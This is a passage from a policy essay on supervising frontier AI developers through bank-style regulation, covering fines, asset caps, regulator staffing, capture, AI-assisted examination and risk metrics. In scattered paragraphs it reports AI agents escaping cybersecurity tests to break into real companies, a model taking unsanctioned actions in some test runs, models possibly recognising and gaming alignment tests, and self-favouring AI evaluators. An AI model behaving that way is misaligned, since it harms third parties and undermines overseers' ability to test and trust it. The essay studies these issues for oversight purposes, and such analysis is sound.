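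The third examination, at the lender OneMain, found a shared folder named "PASSWORDS" and administrator accounts that still used their original passwords. JD Supra's *DFS Announces Consent Decree* adds that OneMain's auditors had already identified several of the problems. Unlike Healthplex, OneMain and First American knew about their weaknesses and did not fix them, so a stronger threat of sanctions might have changed what they did.

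Delta Dental's technical affiliate patched the servers on June 1, 2023, the day the maker of the company's file-transfer software announced a flaw. It confirmed on July 6 that hackers had taken files, but Delta Dental did not tell DFS until December 15, according to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026). The order forbids Delta Dental to claim the penalty from an insurer or deduct it from its taxes, Pillsbury notes, so the company has to bear the cost itself. DFS brought both this case and the Healthplex case under the rule as it stood before its 2023 amendments, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* (2026), so they provide little evidence about the tougher version.

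The table cannot show how often supervision works. If an examiner persuades a bank to turn on MFA and no breach follows, there is no public order. The table would also show fewer penalties whether DFS had become better at supervision or had stopped looking for violations.

### Do rules and fines reduce the harm?

Counting breaches before and after 2017 would not show whether Part 500 worked, because the rule made firms report incidents they could previously have kept quiet, and criminals were attacking more often anyway. As with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, researchers also have few similar firms for comparison, because nearly every firm with a DFS license came under the rule within the same two years. A researcher with DFS's data could compare firms just above and just below the revenue limit for the rule's partial exemption.

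Laws that require companies to tell customers about data breaches are easier to study because states adopted them at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. That is a modest benefit from an inexpensive rule, but these laws require companies to disclose breaches, not to run a security program.

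In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that health care organizations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that waited for one. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure prompted the investment, perhaps because organizations bought what the rules required rather than what they most needed.

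The evidence on fines is stronger in other industries. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year, almost entirely because mills learned that their regulator was willing to fine. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

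Publicity can have a similar effect. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, issued press releases about penalties above a set amount, which let Matthew Johnson compare cases just above and below the cutoff. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would.

Frontier developers watch one another closely, so news of a public penalty against one would reach the rest within hours. But the fines in these studies worked where violators had a real chance of getting caught. The mills regularly measured and reported their discharges, and OSHA inspectors could walk into a factory. None of these studies isolates the effect of Part 500, New York's cybersecurity regulation, on financial firms' security.

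### The arithmetic of delay

Economists usually describe deterrence as the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. Suppose an insurer can save $400,000 by delaying a security upgrade for a year, and the penalty for the delay would be $2 million. The expected penalty is larger than the saving only if the insurer thinks it has more than a 20 percent chance of paying.

The actual chance is probably much lower. DFS regulates roughly 3,000 institutions, and until October 2025 it penalized about six companies a year under Part 500. If a tenth were seriously violating the rule at any time, which is a guess, a violator's chance of a penalty would be about 2 percent a year. With a $2 million penalty, the expected penalty is $40,000, a tenth of what the insurer saves. Delay reduces it further, because at 10 percent interest a $2 million penalty due in three and a half years costs the insurer only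 about $1.4 million in today's money.

Most insurers still have good reasons to upgrade, since a breach also brings repair bills, lawsuits and lost customers. An AI developer would bear some similar losses, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Penalties would therefore have to provide more of the incentive to prevent one, and the RAISE Act's penalties are small.

The RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". A company at that threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $20 billion in revenue does so every 26 minutes. DFS fined Order Express, a small money transmitter, $250,000 after it reported a ransomware attack. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) calculates that this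 was at least 3.3 percent of the company's revenue, which was below $7.5 million. That percentage is more than 16 times the maximum for a first violation by a developer at the RAISE Act's revenue threshold.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue expects its next model to raise sales by 10 percent. Each week of delay then costs it about $38 million in sales. If it skips a week of tests that it promised in its safety framework, the maximum penalty for a repeat violation, $3 million, would be less than a tenth of those sales, even if the developer were certain to be penalized.

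A court might count violations separately, so ten skipped tests could cost up to $28 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine). The lawsuit would also reveal the company's internal messages to its customers, including banks and government agencies that care about broken safety promises. That exposure may matter more to a large developer than the penalty.

Larger fines can also discourage reporting. Suppose a developer is unsure whether an incident meets the legal definition. If it reports, it expects a 50 percent chance of a $1 million penalty for whatever the state finds. If it stays silent, it expects a 5 percent chance of a $3 million penalty. The expected cost is $500,000 for reporting and $150,000 for silence, and doubling both penalties would double the gap. With the original penalties, examinations that raised the chance of discovery to 20 percent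 would make reporting cheaper, because the expected cost of silence would rise to $600,000. Much smaller penalties for prompt reports would have a similar effect.

### SolarWinds and the difficulty of suing over security statements

The attorney general has to win in court, or at least credibly threaten to. The most similar case, a lawsuit over a company's published security claims, ended without a penalty.

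SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 its customers learned that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in its software updates. Up to 18,000 customers had installed those updates. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. A "Security Statement" on the company's website had described strong passwords and strict limits on employees' access, while employees were writing to each other that both were poor.

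In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, let the SEC pursue its claim about the Security Statement because the SEC had plausibly alleged that specific factual promises in it were false. He dismissed the claims about vaguer boasts in blog posts and press releases. He also rejected the SEC's argument that a law on companies' internal accounting controls covered their cybersecurity. In November 2025, under new leadership, the SEC dropped the rest of the case against both defendants and gave up the right to bring it again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases.

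The ruling helps New York more than the case's outcome does. If a developer's safety framework promised a named test before each release and the developer skipped it, the attorney general could probably sue, because the claim would resemble the part of the case that survived. A developer that promised only "rigorous" testing would be harder to sue, and its lawyers would know that. New York's RAISE Act also suits such a case better than the law the SEC had, because the attorney general would not need to stretch an accounting law or prove that anyone misled investors.

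The case is also discouraging for people who do safety work, because Brown spent two years as a defendant, partly over what the security staff had written down. A change of leadership ended the case almost five years after the hack became public. A future attorney general of New York could likewise end a case inherited from a predecessor.

### Europe's larger fines

The European Union can threaten a more expensive penalty. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a company simply for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

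The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 3 percent is $15 million, which is 15 times New York's maximum for a first violation. For the developer with $20 billion, it is $600 million. If that company thought it had more than about a 6 percent chance of paying the full amount, the expected fine would exceed the $38 million gained by skipping a week of tests.

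Actual fines may be far below the maximum. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lets the Commission fine a company up to 6 percent of its revenue. The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, two years after opening the case. It fined the social network X €120 million.

The first cases under the AI Act may involve OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information about models that had escaped from cybersecurity tests, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Formal investigations could begin as early as December, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. They would concern agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

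Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked real companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that their tests were internal and therefore exempt. The Commission can answer that the tests stopped being internal when the agents attacked real companies. If the companies are right, the largest fines now available would not cover some of their most dangerous work, because those fines would apply only once a model went on the market.

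### Limiting a bank's growth

A company that has paid a fine can carry on as before. Regulators can also restrict a company's business until it fixes the problem. The best-known example is the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets.

Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank also had to replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year, according to the Federal Reserve's announcement, which House Financial Services Committee Democrats cite in a letter about the bank. According to Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025), Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, wanted to keep the bank from expanding until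 it could do so safely.

To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to make its board more effective, improve its compliance and risk programs across the company, and have an independent reviewer check the work (Wells Fargo, 2025). The Federal Reserve then made its own assessment and removed the cap on June 3, 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 2026, when the bank had completed a second outside review and shown that the improvements worked. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that the repairs had "spanned nearly a decade".

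The cap probably cost the bank far more than any fine. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, Bank of America's assets grew by about 43 percent while Wells Fargo's shrank slightly. If Wells Fargo had kept pace, it would have had roughly $850 billion more in assets by the end of 2024. At an annual profit of 1 percent, those assets would have earned more than $8 billion a year. This estimate is likely too high, since the scandal would have slowed the bank's growth anyway and new assets often earn less than old ones. But the bank's largest settlement over the fake accounts, with the Justice Department and the SEC in 2020, was a one-time payment of $3 billion.

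Michael Barr, who had led the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of SVB, credited the repairs to management, the board and "strict supervision holding the firm accountable", according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The cap gave managers a strong reason to cooperate, but the repairs still took seven years, and the chief executive who began them left after about a year. The bank stood to gain billions of dollars a year from the cap's removal, so lack of motivation cannot have been the only obstacle. A much larger fine in 2018 might not have produced a better-run bank any sooner. The cap did keep a badly run bank from growing during the repairs.

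Other regulators have used narrower or more adjustable limits:

- India's central bank stopped HDFC Bank from signing up new credit card customers in December 2020, after repeated computer outages, and let it resume the following August.
- Germany's regulator limited the online bank N26 to 50,000 new customers a month from late 2021, over weak controls against money laundering. It later raised the limit slightly and removed it in June 2024.
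- In October 2024 the OCC capped the assets of TD Bank's American banks at $434 billion, also over money laundering. If they miss their deadlines for repairs, the OCC can make them shrink by up to 7 percent.

A restriction has little effect on a firm if it covers only a sideline. When DFS penalized Carnival, the company also gave up its license to sell insurance in New York, according to Hunton's *NYDFS Imposes Fine of $5 Million on Carnival for Cybersecurity Breaches*, but it continued to sell cruises, its main business.

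### What would an asset cap for an AI developer look like?

The nearest equivalent would freeze the amount of computing power that a developer uses for training and research until it had fixed a serious problem that supervisors had found and an outside reviewer had confirmed the fix. Unlike a dollar cap on a bank's assets, this limit would loosen over time, because engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could do with its frozen supply what once took eight times as much. The SAFE AI draft's limit on capability growth would avoid this problem if officials could measure capability.

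Blocking the next release would be simpler and would immediately cost the developer money. But staff could keep using the model internally, and might use it more if the company could not sell it.

Seven years would also be far too long. A developer that could not grow for even one year would probably fall behind its rivals. That would make the threat powerful, but officials might be reluctant to carry it out, and if they did, customers might move to a less careful competitor. A limit that started small and tightened on fixed dates, as TD's can, would be easier to impose. It would also need exceptions for work that reduces the danger. In 2020 the Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo exclude emergency loans to small businesses from its cap, and an AI supervisor could similarly exclude computing used for safety tests and security repairs.

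A supervisor could also tailor the restriction to the weakness. In the earlier example, one engineer is three weeks behind in reviewing a monitor's flags on an unreleased model. The supervisor could limit staff use of the model to a level at which the developer can review every flag within a day. The developer could double that limit by doubling its reviewing capacity. Unlike Wells Fargo, it would not have to wait for anyone to judge its whole culture. The supervisor would have to check that the developer had not raised the limit by making the monitor less sensitive.

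## Can a regulator get the staff, money and access it needs?

A supervisor needs someone on staff who understands a developer's monitor to tell whether the developer has made it less sensitive. Bank regulators employ thousands of specialists for this kind of work and still don't have enough. An AI supervisor would need far fewer, but AI companies pay such specialists much more than governments usually do.

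### What supervision takes in finance

In March 2025, DFS had 1,359 employees and a $345 million budget to regulate more than 3,000 institutions, according to Insurance Journal. That is fewer than one employee for every two institutions, and many of those employees handle licenses, insurance rates or consumer complaints. The department's cybersecurity division covers roughly the same 3,000 firms.

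Harris (2024), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2025 Executive Budget*, told lawmakers that when she took over DFS in 2021, it was underfunded and had high turnover, decades-old computer systems and backlogs in every division. She tracked every filing more than 60 days old and drew up a five-year plan to staff the department fully. The governor and the legislature then fully funded it for the first time in its history. By March 2025, DFS had cleared more than 30,000 overdue filings and hired its first class of trainee examiners since 2018.

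But DFS keeps losing staff. An analysis by a state employees' union, PEF (2025), shows that DFS expected to lose 194 people in the coming budget year and hire 244. It would have to replace about one employee in seven before it could grow.

Vacancies can weaken supervision. In its review of Signature Bank's failure, the FDIC reported that since 2020 an average of 40 percent of the large-bank positions in its New York office had been empty or filled by temporary staff.

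The largest banks get far more attention. In 2012, about 70 OCC staff and 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase, according to the *New York Times*. That year, one of the bank's trading units lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. Neither agency had examiners in the unit's London or New York offices. Even with about 110 people at one company, supervisors can miss a danger if they send them to the wrong departments.

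### Fewer federal examiners, with less room to act

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut the staff of its central supervision division in Washington by 30 percent, from nearly 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, mostly through voluntary departures. The regional Reserve Banks employ most of the examiners, but staff from the Washington division sit on the committees that compare the eight largest banks, so the cut falls partly on people who look for dangers across the whole industry. Tarullo mentions the departure of "so many experienced supervisors" under recent policies.

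Examiners also have less freedom. OCC and FDIC examiners must now apply their agencies' narrower standard for findings. The Federal Reserve published operating principles in November 2025 that direct its examiners to concentrate on material financial risk and to rely as far as possible on other agencies' examinations.

In October 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the agencies to scrap the policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

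An examiner might find that a bank takes six weeks to patch its servers. A few years ago that might have been a minor problem, because few criminals could exploit a new flaw so quickly. If AI tools let them do it in a day, the same delay becomes much more dangerous. In principle, the new standard allows the examiner to act on this, since it covers practices that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. But she still has to build a case that the harm is likely and get her superiors to approve it, while the servers stay unpatched. Warren's objection is therefore stronger as a point about speed than as a claim that the rule forbids such findings.

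State banking agencies are one possible source of trained staff. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that these agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting a bank's AI. An examiner who has used the guide will know how to ask who approved a model and who checks its output, but won't necessarily know how to test whether a model can help somebody build a weapon.

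### DIGIT's first hire and what a levy could buy

In February, DFS's acting superintendent described DIGIT as a "stand-alone office supported by DFS" in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (Asrow, 2026). Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, joined as deputy director in September. Spangler reports that Gilman is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham. DFS staff are helping, but the state does not appear to have announced the office's total staff or budget.

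A lawyer is a sensible first hire for DIGIT's current work. If five large developers each send a risk summary every quarter, the office will receive 20 a year, plus any incident reports. A small team could read them closely, but examining the developers themselves would take a much larger team with different skills.

DFS has built a technical team quickly before. According to Harris, its virtual currency unit grew from a handful of people to more than 60 in just over two years. A levy on virtual currency firms supports this work, and PEF lists about $15.5 million for it in the 2025–26 budget proposal. If the unit still had about 60 people, that would be roughly $260,000 per person, including benefits and overhead.

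The Federal Reserve assigns 15 to 20 people to each of the largest banks, which gives a rough idea of what close supervision of AI developers would cost. Supervising five developers with teams of 20 would take 100 people. At $500,000 each, a guess that allows for higher pay and some equipment, they would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million per developer if the companies paid equally. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 2 percent for one that takes in $500 million, so the levy formula would matter mainly to smaller companies.

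The developers can afford to pay for examiners, but New York may not be able to use the levy for that purpose. The levy covers the cost of administering the RAISE Act, which does not mention examinations, so a developer could object to that use. The legislature also has to approve DIGIT's spending.

Pay is a harder problem. DFS's proposed payroll for 2025–26 averages about $158,000 per employee. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Federal bank agencies can pay more than most of the civil service because a 1989 law lets them set their own salaries. DIGIT would probably need a similar exemption from ordinary state pay rules.

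New York would also compete with other governments for staff. California's governor ordered officials in September to speed up a system of independent AI audits, according to StateScoop, and Illinois will need auditors by 2028. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. That would pay for 200 people at the cost per person given above, and CAISI and DIGIT would want many of the same top candidates.

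### Britain has the testers and Europe has the powers

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people who understand frontier models. The institute opened in November 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, including a special allowance on top of normal civil service pay.

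Those salaries are well below what the companies offer, so pay alone cannot explain why researchers joined the institute. It also gave them access to unreleased models, a lot of computing power and the freedom to publish much of their work. A regulator that mostly reviewed paperwork would find it harder to attract the same people.

The institute cannot force developers to admit its staff. It tests models under voluntary agreements, so developers can limit what the testers see or how long they have.

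The European AI Office can demand access, but its staff of more than 125 in 2025 was spread across model safety, research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. Many of its technical posts were in a contract grade that started at around €50,000 a year before allowances, and they were generally open only to EU citizens. The Commission has also offered about €9 million in contracts for outside specialists to help it evaluate dangerous capabilities.

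| Office | Staff | Money | Technical pay | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFS virtual currency unit | More than 60 in 2024 | About $15.5 million a year from a levy | Set by the state | Yes, over the firms it licenses |
| DIGIT | A deputy director, with help from DFS | A levy, amount not announced | Set by the state | No express power |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year | £65,000 to £145,000 | No |
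| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, in all roles | Part of the Commission's budget | From about €50,000, before allowances | Yes |

Outside contractors can run tests that the agency lacks the staff to run, but the agency still needs employees who can judge whether those tests are sound. Otherwise, an AI company might challenge a result that nobody at the agency could defend.

### Do supervisors come to see things the industry's way?

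Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. This can happen because officials hope for a job in the industry, or because they absorb its view of what is normal.

The best-known inside account of the second kind comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the bank. They described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their bosses and weakened their conclusions to reach a consensus. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people willing to ask awkward questions, even if they were disruptive.

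The New York Fed never formally adopted the report, which became public through the commission that investigated the crisis. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and refused to change that conclusion when a superior pressed her. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling what had happened. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and reporters who heard the recordings found some of the caution Beim had described.

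Beim's interviews were candid, but they came from one institution just after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations. Studies of regulators' later careers cover many more people and give a more mixed picture:

- DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied SEC lawyers and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively. They may have wanted to show how good they were.
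- Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found the opposite among patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other likely employers.
- Cornaggia and colleagues (2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that were about to hire them.

The bank studies by Lucca and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues found little sign that examiners went easy on banks to get jobs. An AI examiner may be more tempted to do so. Her skills would be most valuable to a handful of companies, including the one she examines, and a job at one of them could multiply her pay. Like the patent examiners, she would be able to see who her likely employers were.

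#### Rotation, waiting periods and outside review

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) provide good evidence for rotating examiners between firms. They studied a bank in Argentina whose loan officers normally handed their borrowers to a colleague after three years. As the handover approached, officers reported more bad news about those borrowers, apparently because a successor would soon find it anyway. An AI supervisor could expect a similar effect from rotation, but with about five developers it would soon run out of new places to send people. Each move would also take an examiner away from a company whose systems they had learned.

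A waiting period stops officials from going straight to a company they oversaw. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. But such restrictions may have drawbacks. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, used federal payroll records to study a related rule that restricts former officials' contact with their old agency if they earned more than a set salary. Salaries bunched just below that level, which suggests that some officials gave up raises to avoid the restriction. A year is also a long time in AI research, so a strict rule could discourage good engineers from joining an agency. The agency could reduce this problem by paying them during the wait.

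Henderson and Tung (2012) proposed paying bank examiners a bonus tied to the market price of a bundle of shares and debt from the bank they examine. Tarullo objects that investors cannot price a danger they do not know about, and that a bank may fail years after the examiner has moved on. The idea suits AI even less, because a developer's shares might rise while the risk to everyone else grew.

Outside reviewers can at least establish who knew what. Congress's auditors suggested naming the officials who must decide whether to escalate a finding and giving them a deadline, which Tarullo thinks would help a little. But the reviews of the 2023 failures repeated much of what the Federal Reserve had recommended after reviewing its own failures before the 2008 crisis. Reviewers diagnosed the problem well both times, but the agencies did not fix it after the first review.

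### Confidential files attract thieves

A supervisor with good access collects secrets from every company it oversees, so one break-in can expose them all. In February 2025 the OCC discovered that hackers had taken over an administrator's account and were reading its officials' email. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been in the system since 2023 and had reached about 150,000 messages, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon then cut back the information they sent to the OCC electronically, so the agency also lost some of its access.

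In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings and stole unpublished earnings reports. Traders used them to make more than $4 million.

Leaking an AI supervisor's files could do more harm than leaking an early earnings report. A full test report might list the questions that get past a model's filters, and a security review might describe how to reach its weights. Examiners could reduce the risk by reading such material at the developer's office and taking away only their own conclusions. Later reviewers would then have less evidence of what the examiners saw, so the developer would have to keep the originals, with a digital fingerprint to show that nobody had altered them.

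### Sharing reports between states

States would benefit from sharing what developers tell them, because an incident that looks minor to DIGIT might look serious to a California official who has seen two others like it. Under Narayan's proposal, states would share reports over the financial regulators' existing platform, and this would not require new legislation.

Bank regulators that supervise the same company can already divide an examination and use one another's findings, under agreements to keep the material confidential. The state regulators' umbrella group runs online systems through which members share licensing records and conduct joint examinations. AI regulators could use similar accounts and access controls, which would be faster and probably safer than building a new system or emailing files.

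New York's law lets DFS decide whether to share incident reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. But New York's exemption from freedom of information requests does not bind other states, so a journalist or competitor might be able to request a shared report from a state that received it. States would need to check their own records laws before accepting reports.

Federal law also lets a bank give its supervisor documents covered by lawyer-client privilege without losing that privilege against anyone else. The RAISE Act does not appear to give AI developers the same protection. A developer whose lawyers had investigated an escaped agent might therefore tell DIGIT as little as possible, fearing that anyone the agent harmed could use the investigation in court.

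Each additional copy also gives attackers another target. If ten agencies each kept a copy and each had an independent 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 18 percent. A shared platform could let officials read a report without downloading it, but a break-in at the platform would expose everything on it. The states could start by sharing incident summaries, which are useful for spotting patterns and would do less harm if they leaked.

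### AI as an examiner's assistant

Tarullo considers AI the best hope for fixing supervision, in large part because expert staff are scarce, though he admits that the suggestion has "a certain deus ex machina feel".

Besides the numbers that existing models use, Tarullo's model would use banks' public statements and private communications, examiners' confidential reports, and outside assessments of the financial system. It would search these for anomalies and for practices that had preceded trouble elsewhere. The agency would first test the model on simulated examinations. Initially, the model's warnings would only add items to the examiners' normal program, and the agency would base that program on the model only after long and favorable experience.

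A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. The Federal Reserve's staff in Washington already used a model that had indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB, but nobody followed up. Tarullo wants a written record for each warning, which would at least let a reviewer see who had dismissed it.

DFS has begun on a smaller scale, adopting its first policy on its own use of AI at the end of 2025. The policy allows staff to use approved tools in supervision, research and investigations. Asrow argued that using AI also helps the department learn the technology's limits.

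An AI supervisor with a team of ten cannot read a year of a developer's monitoring logs, but a model can, and it could pick out the sessions in which an agent worked around a restriction. However, the best model may come from the company under examination, a problem bank examiners do not face.

A developer that supplied the examiner's model might learn from the examiner's queries what the examiner was looking for. It could also change the model or withdraw it during a dispute. The model's reviews might also be biased toward the developer, even if nobody intended that. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that language models tended to score their own summaries above other texts that people judged equally good. If a developer's staff use its model to draft their safety reports, the same model could rate those reports too highly when the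 examiner uses it to review them.

The agency could run the model on its own computers so that the developer could not see its queries or alter the model. It could also use a rival's model to review the same records and send any disagreements to a person, though two models with similar training may miss the same problems. An open-weight model would make the agency less dependent on any supplier, but it would probably be less capable.

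The agency should also test the model before relying on it. Staff could plant 40 faults in copies of old records, 20 in those of the company that made the model and 20 in a rival's. If the model found 18 of the faults in the rival's records but only 11 in its maker's, examiners should not use it to review the maker's records. Planting realistic faults requires engineers who know what real ones look like, so the agency would still have to hire some of the engineers it had hoped to do without.

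## What could an examiner of an AI company measure?

An agency that hired those engineers would still have to decide what they should measure. Bank regulators cannot observe a bank's risk of failure, as Tarullo notes, so they use capital and liquidity as proxies. AI examiners would need proxies for the risk of a catastrophe, and those available now are weaker than capital and liquidity.

### What a capital ratio shows

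Suppose a bank holds $100 million in business loans, $100 million in home mortgages and $100 million in government bonds, and has $15 million of capital. In a simple version of the international rules, the business loans count in full, the mortgages at half their value and the bonds at zero. That makes $150 million of risk-weighted assets, so the bank's capital ratio is 10 percent, above the 8 percent minimum.

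The ratio can be misleading. If borrowers will never repay $6 million of the business loans and the bank hasn't recorded the loss, its real capital is $9 million and its real ratio is about 6 percent. If rising interest rates cut the value of the bonds by $12 million, most banks are allowed to leave that loss out of the ratio, as SVB did.

The ratio is still useful because a bank with more capital can survive larger losses, whatever causes them. Accountants also have agreed rules for calculating capital, and economists can compare it with more than a century of bank failures. No measurement of an AI model has all these advantages.

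### The substitutes available in AI

One substitute is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger protections. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in a private version and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

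If a company's duties begin at a fixed number, it has a reason to prefer an estimate just below that number, as banks preferred 364-day credit lines. If the number is twice the normal speed of research, for example, the company has a reason to prefer an estimate of 1.97 times, though research at that speed is hardly safer. A company that writes its own thresholds can also move them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

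Whether a test reveals misbehavior can depend on how many times an examiner runs it. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, five runs would have had about a 31 percent chance of showing no such actions. If a model misbehaves in only one run in 1,000, 43 runs will miss it about 96 percent of the time, but it would happen about 100 times a day at a company with 100,000 daily sessions. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the 9-in-43 rate does not describe ordinary customer use.

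Tests also become less useful as models improve. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models now score too high on the company's best task-based tests of research ability for those tests to tell them apart. Good behavior on tests is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

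A security level describes a company's protections, such as filters on dangerous requests and limits on who can copy the weights, but it does not show whether they work. According to the same commentary, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. An examiner who only asked whether the filters existed would probably have missed the gap.

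The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and reported on July 30 that Claude had broken into real computer systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A supervisor that ranked developers by reported incidents would therefore reward those that searched least.

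Capital absorbs a bank's losses, but none of these measurements does the same for an AI developer. The nearest equivalent is a protection that still works when tests fail to detect a problem, such as a sealed test environment or a monitor that can stop a model. An examiner would learn more from checking those protections than from collecting more test scores.

### Independent validation

Banks use mathematical models to estimate, among other things, how many borrowers will default. Under 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, people who did not build a model should check its data and assumptions, and later compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2 percent of borrowers would default and 5 percent did, the bank would have to correct the model or rely on it less.

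In April 2026 the federal bank agencies replaced this guidance with a less prescriptive version that excludes generative AI and AI agents because both are new and changing quickly. The new version therefore does not cover the kind of model frontier developers build, even when a bank uses one.

Outsiders can still check the arguments that developers make about their models. In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

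In this case, METR did much of what a bank's validators do. Anthropic's August report also includes a review of its misalignment assessment that was done by Claude, Anthropic's own model. A bank would be very unlikely to accept that review as independent.

The practice of comparing predictions with outcomes is harder to copy. Banks can check their forecasts against the thousands of loans that go bad every year, but nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. Validators could instead check smaller predictions, such as how well a developer expected its next model to do on a test, or what share of planted attacks it expected its monitor to catch.

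### Stress tests

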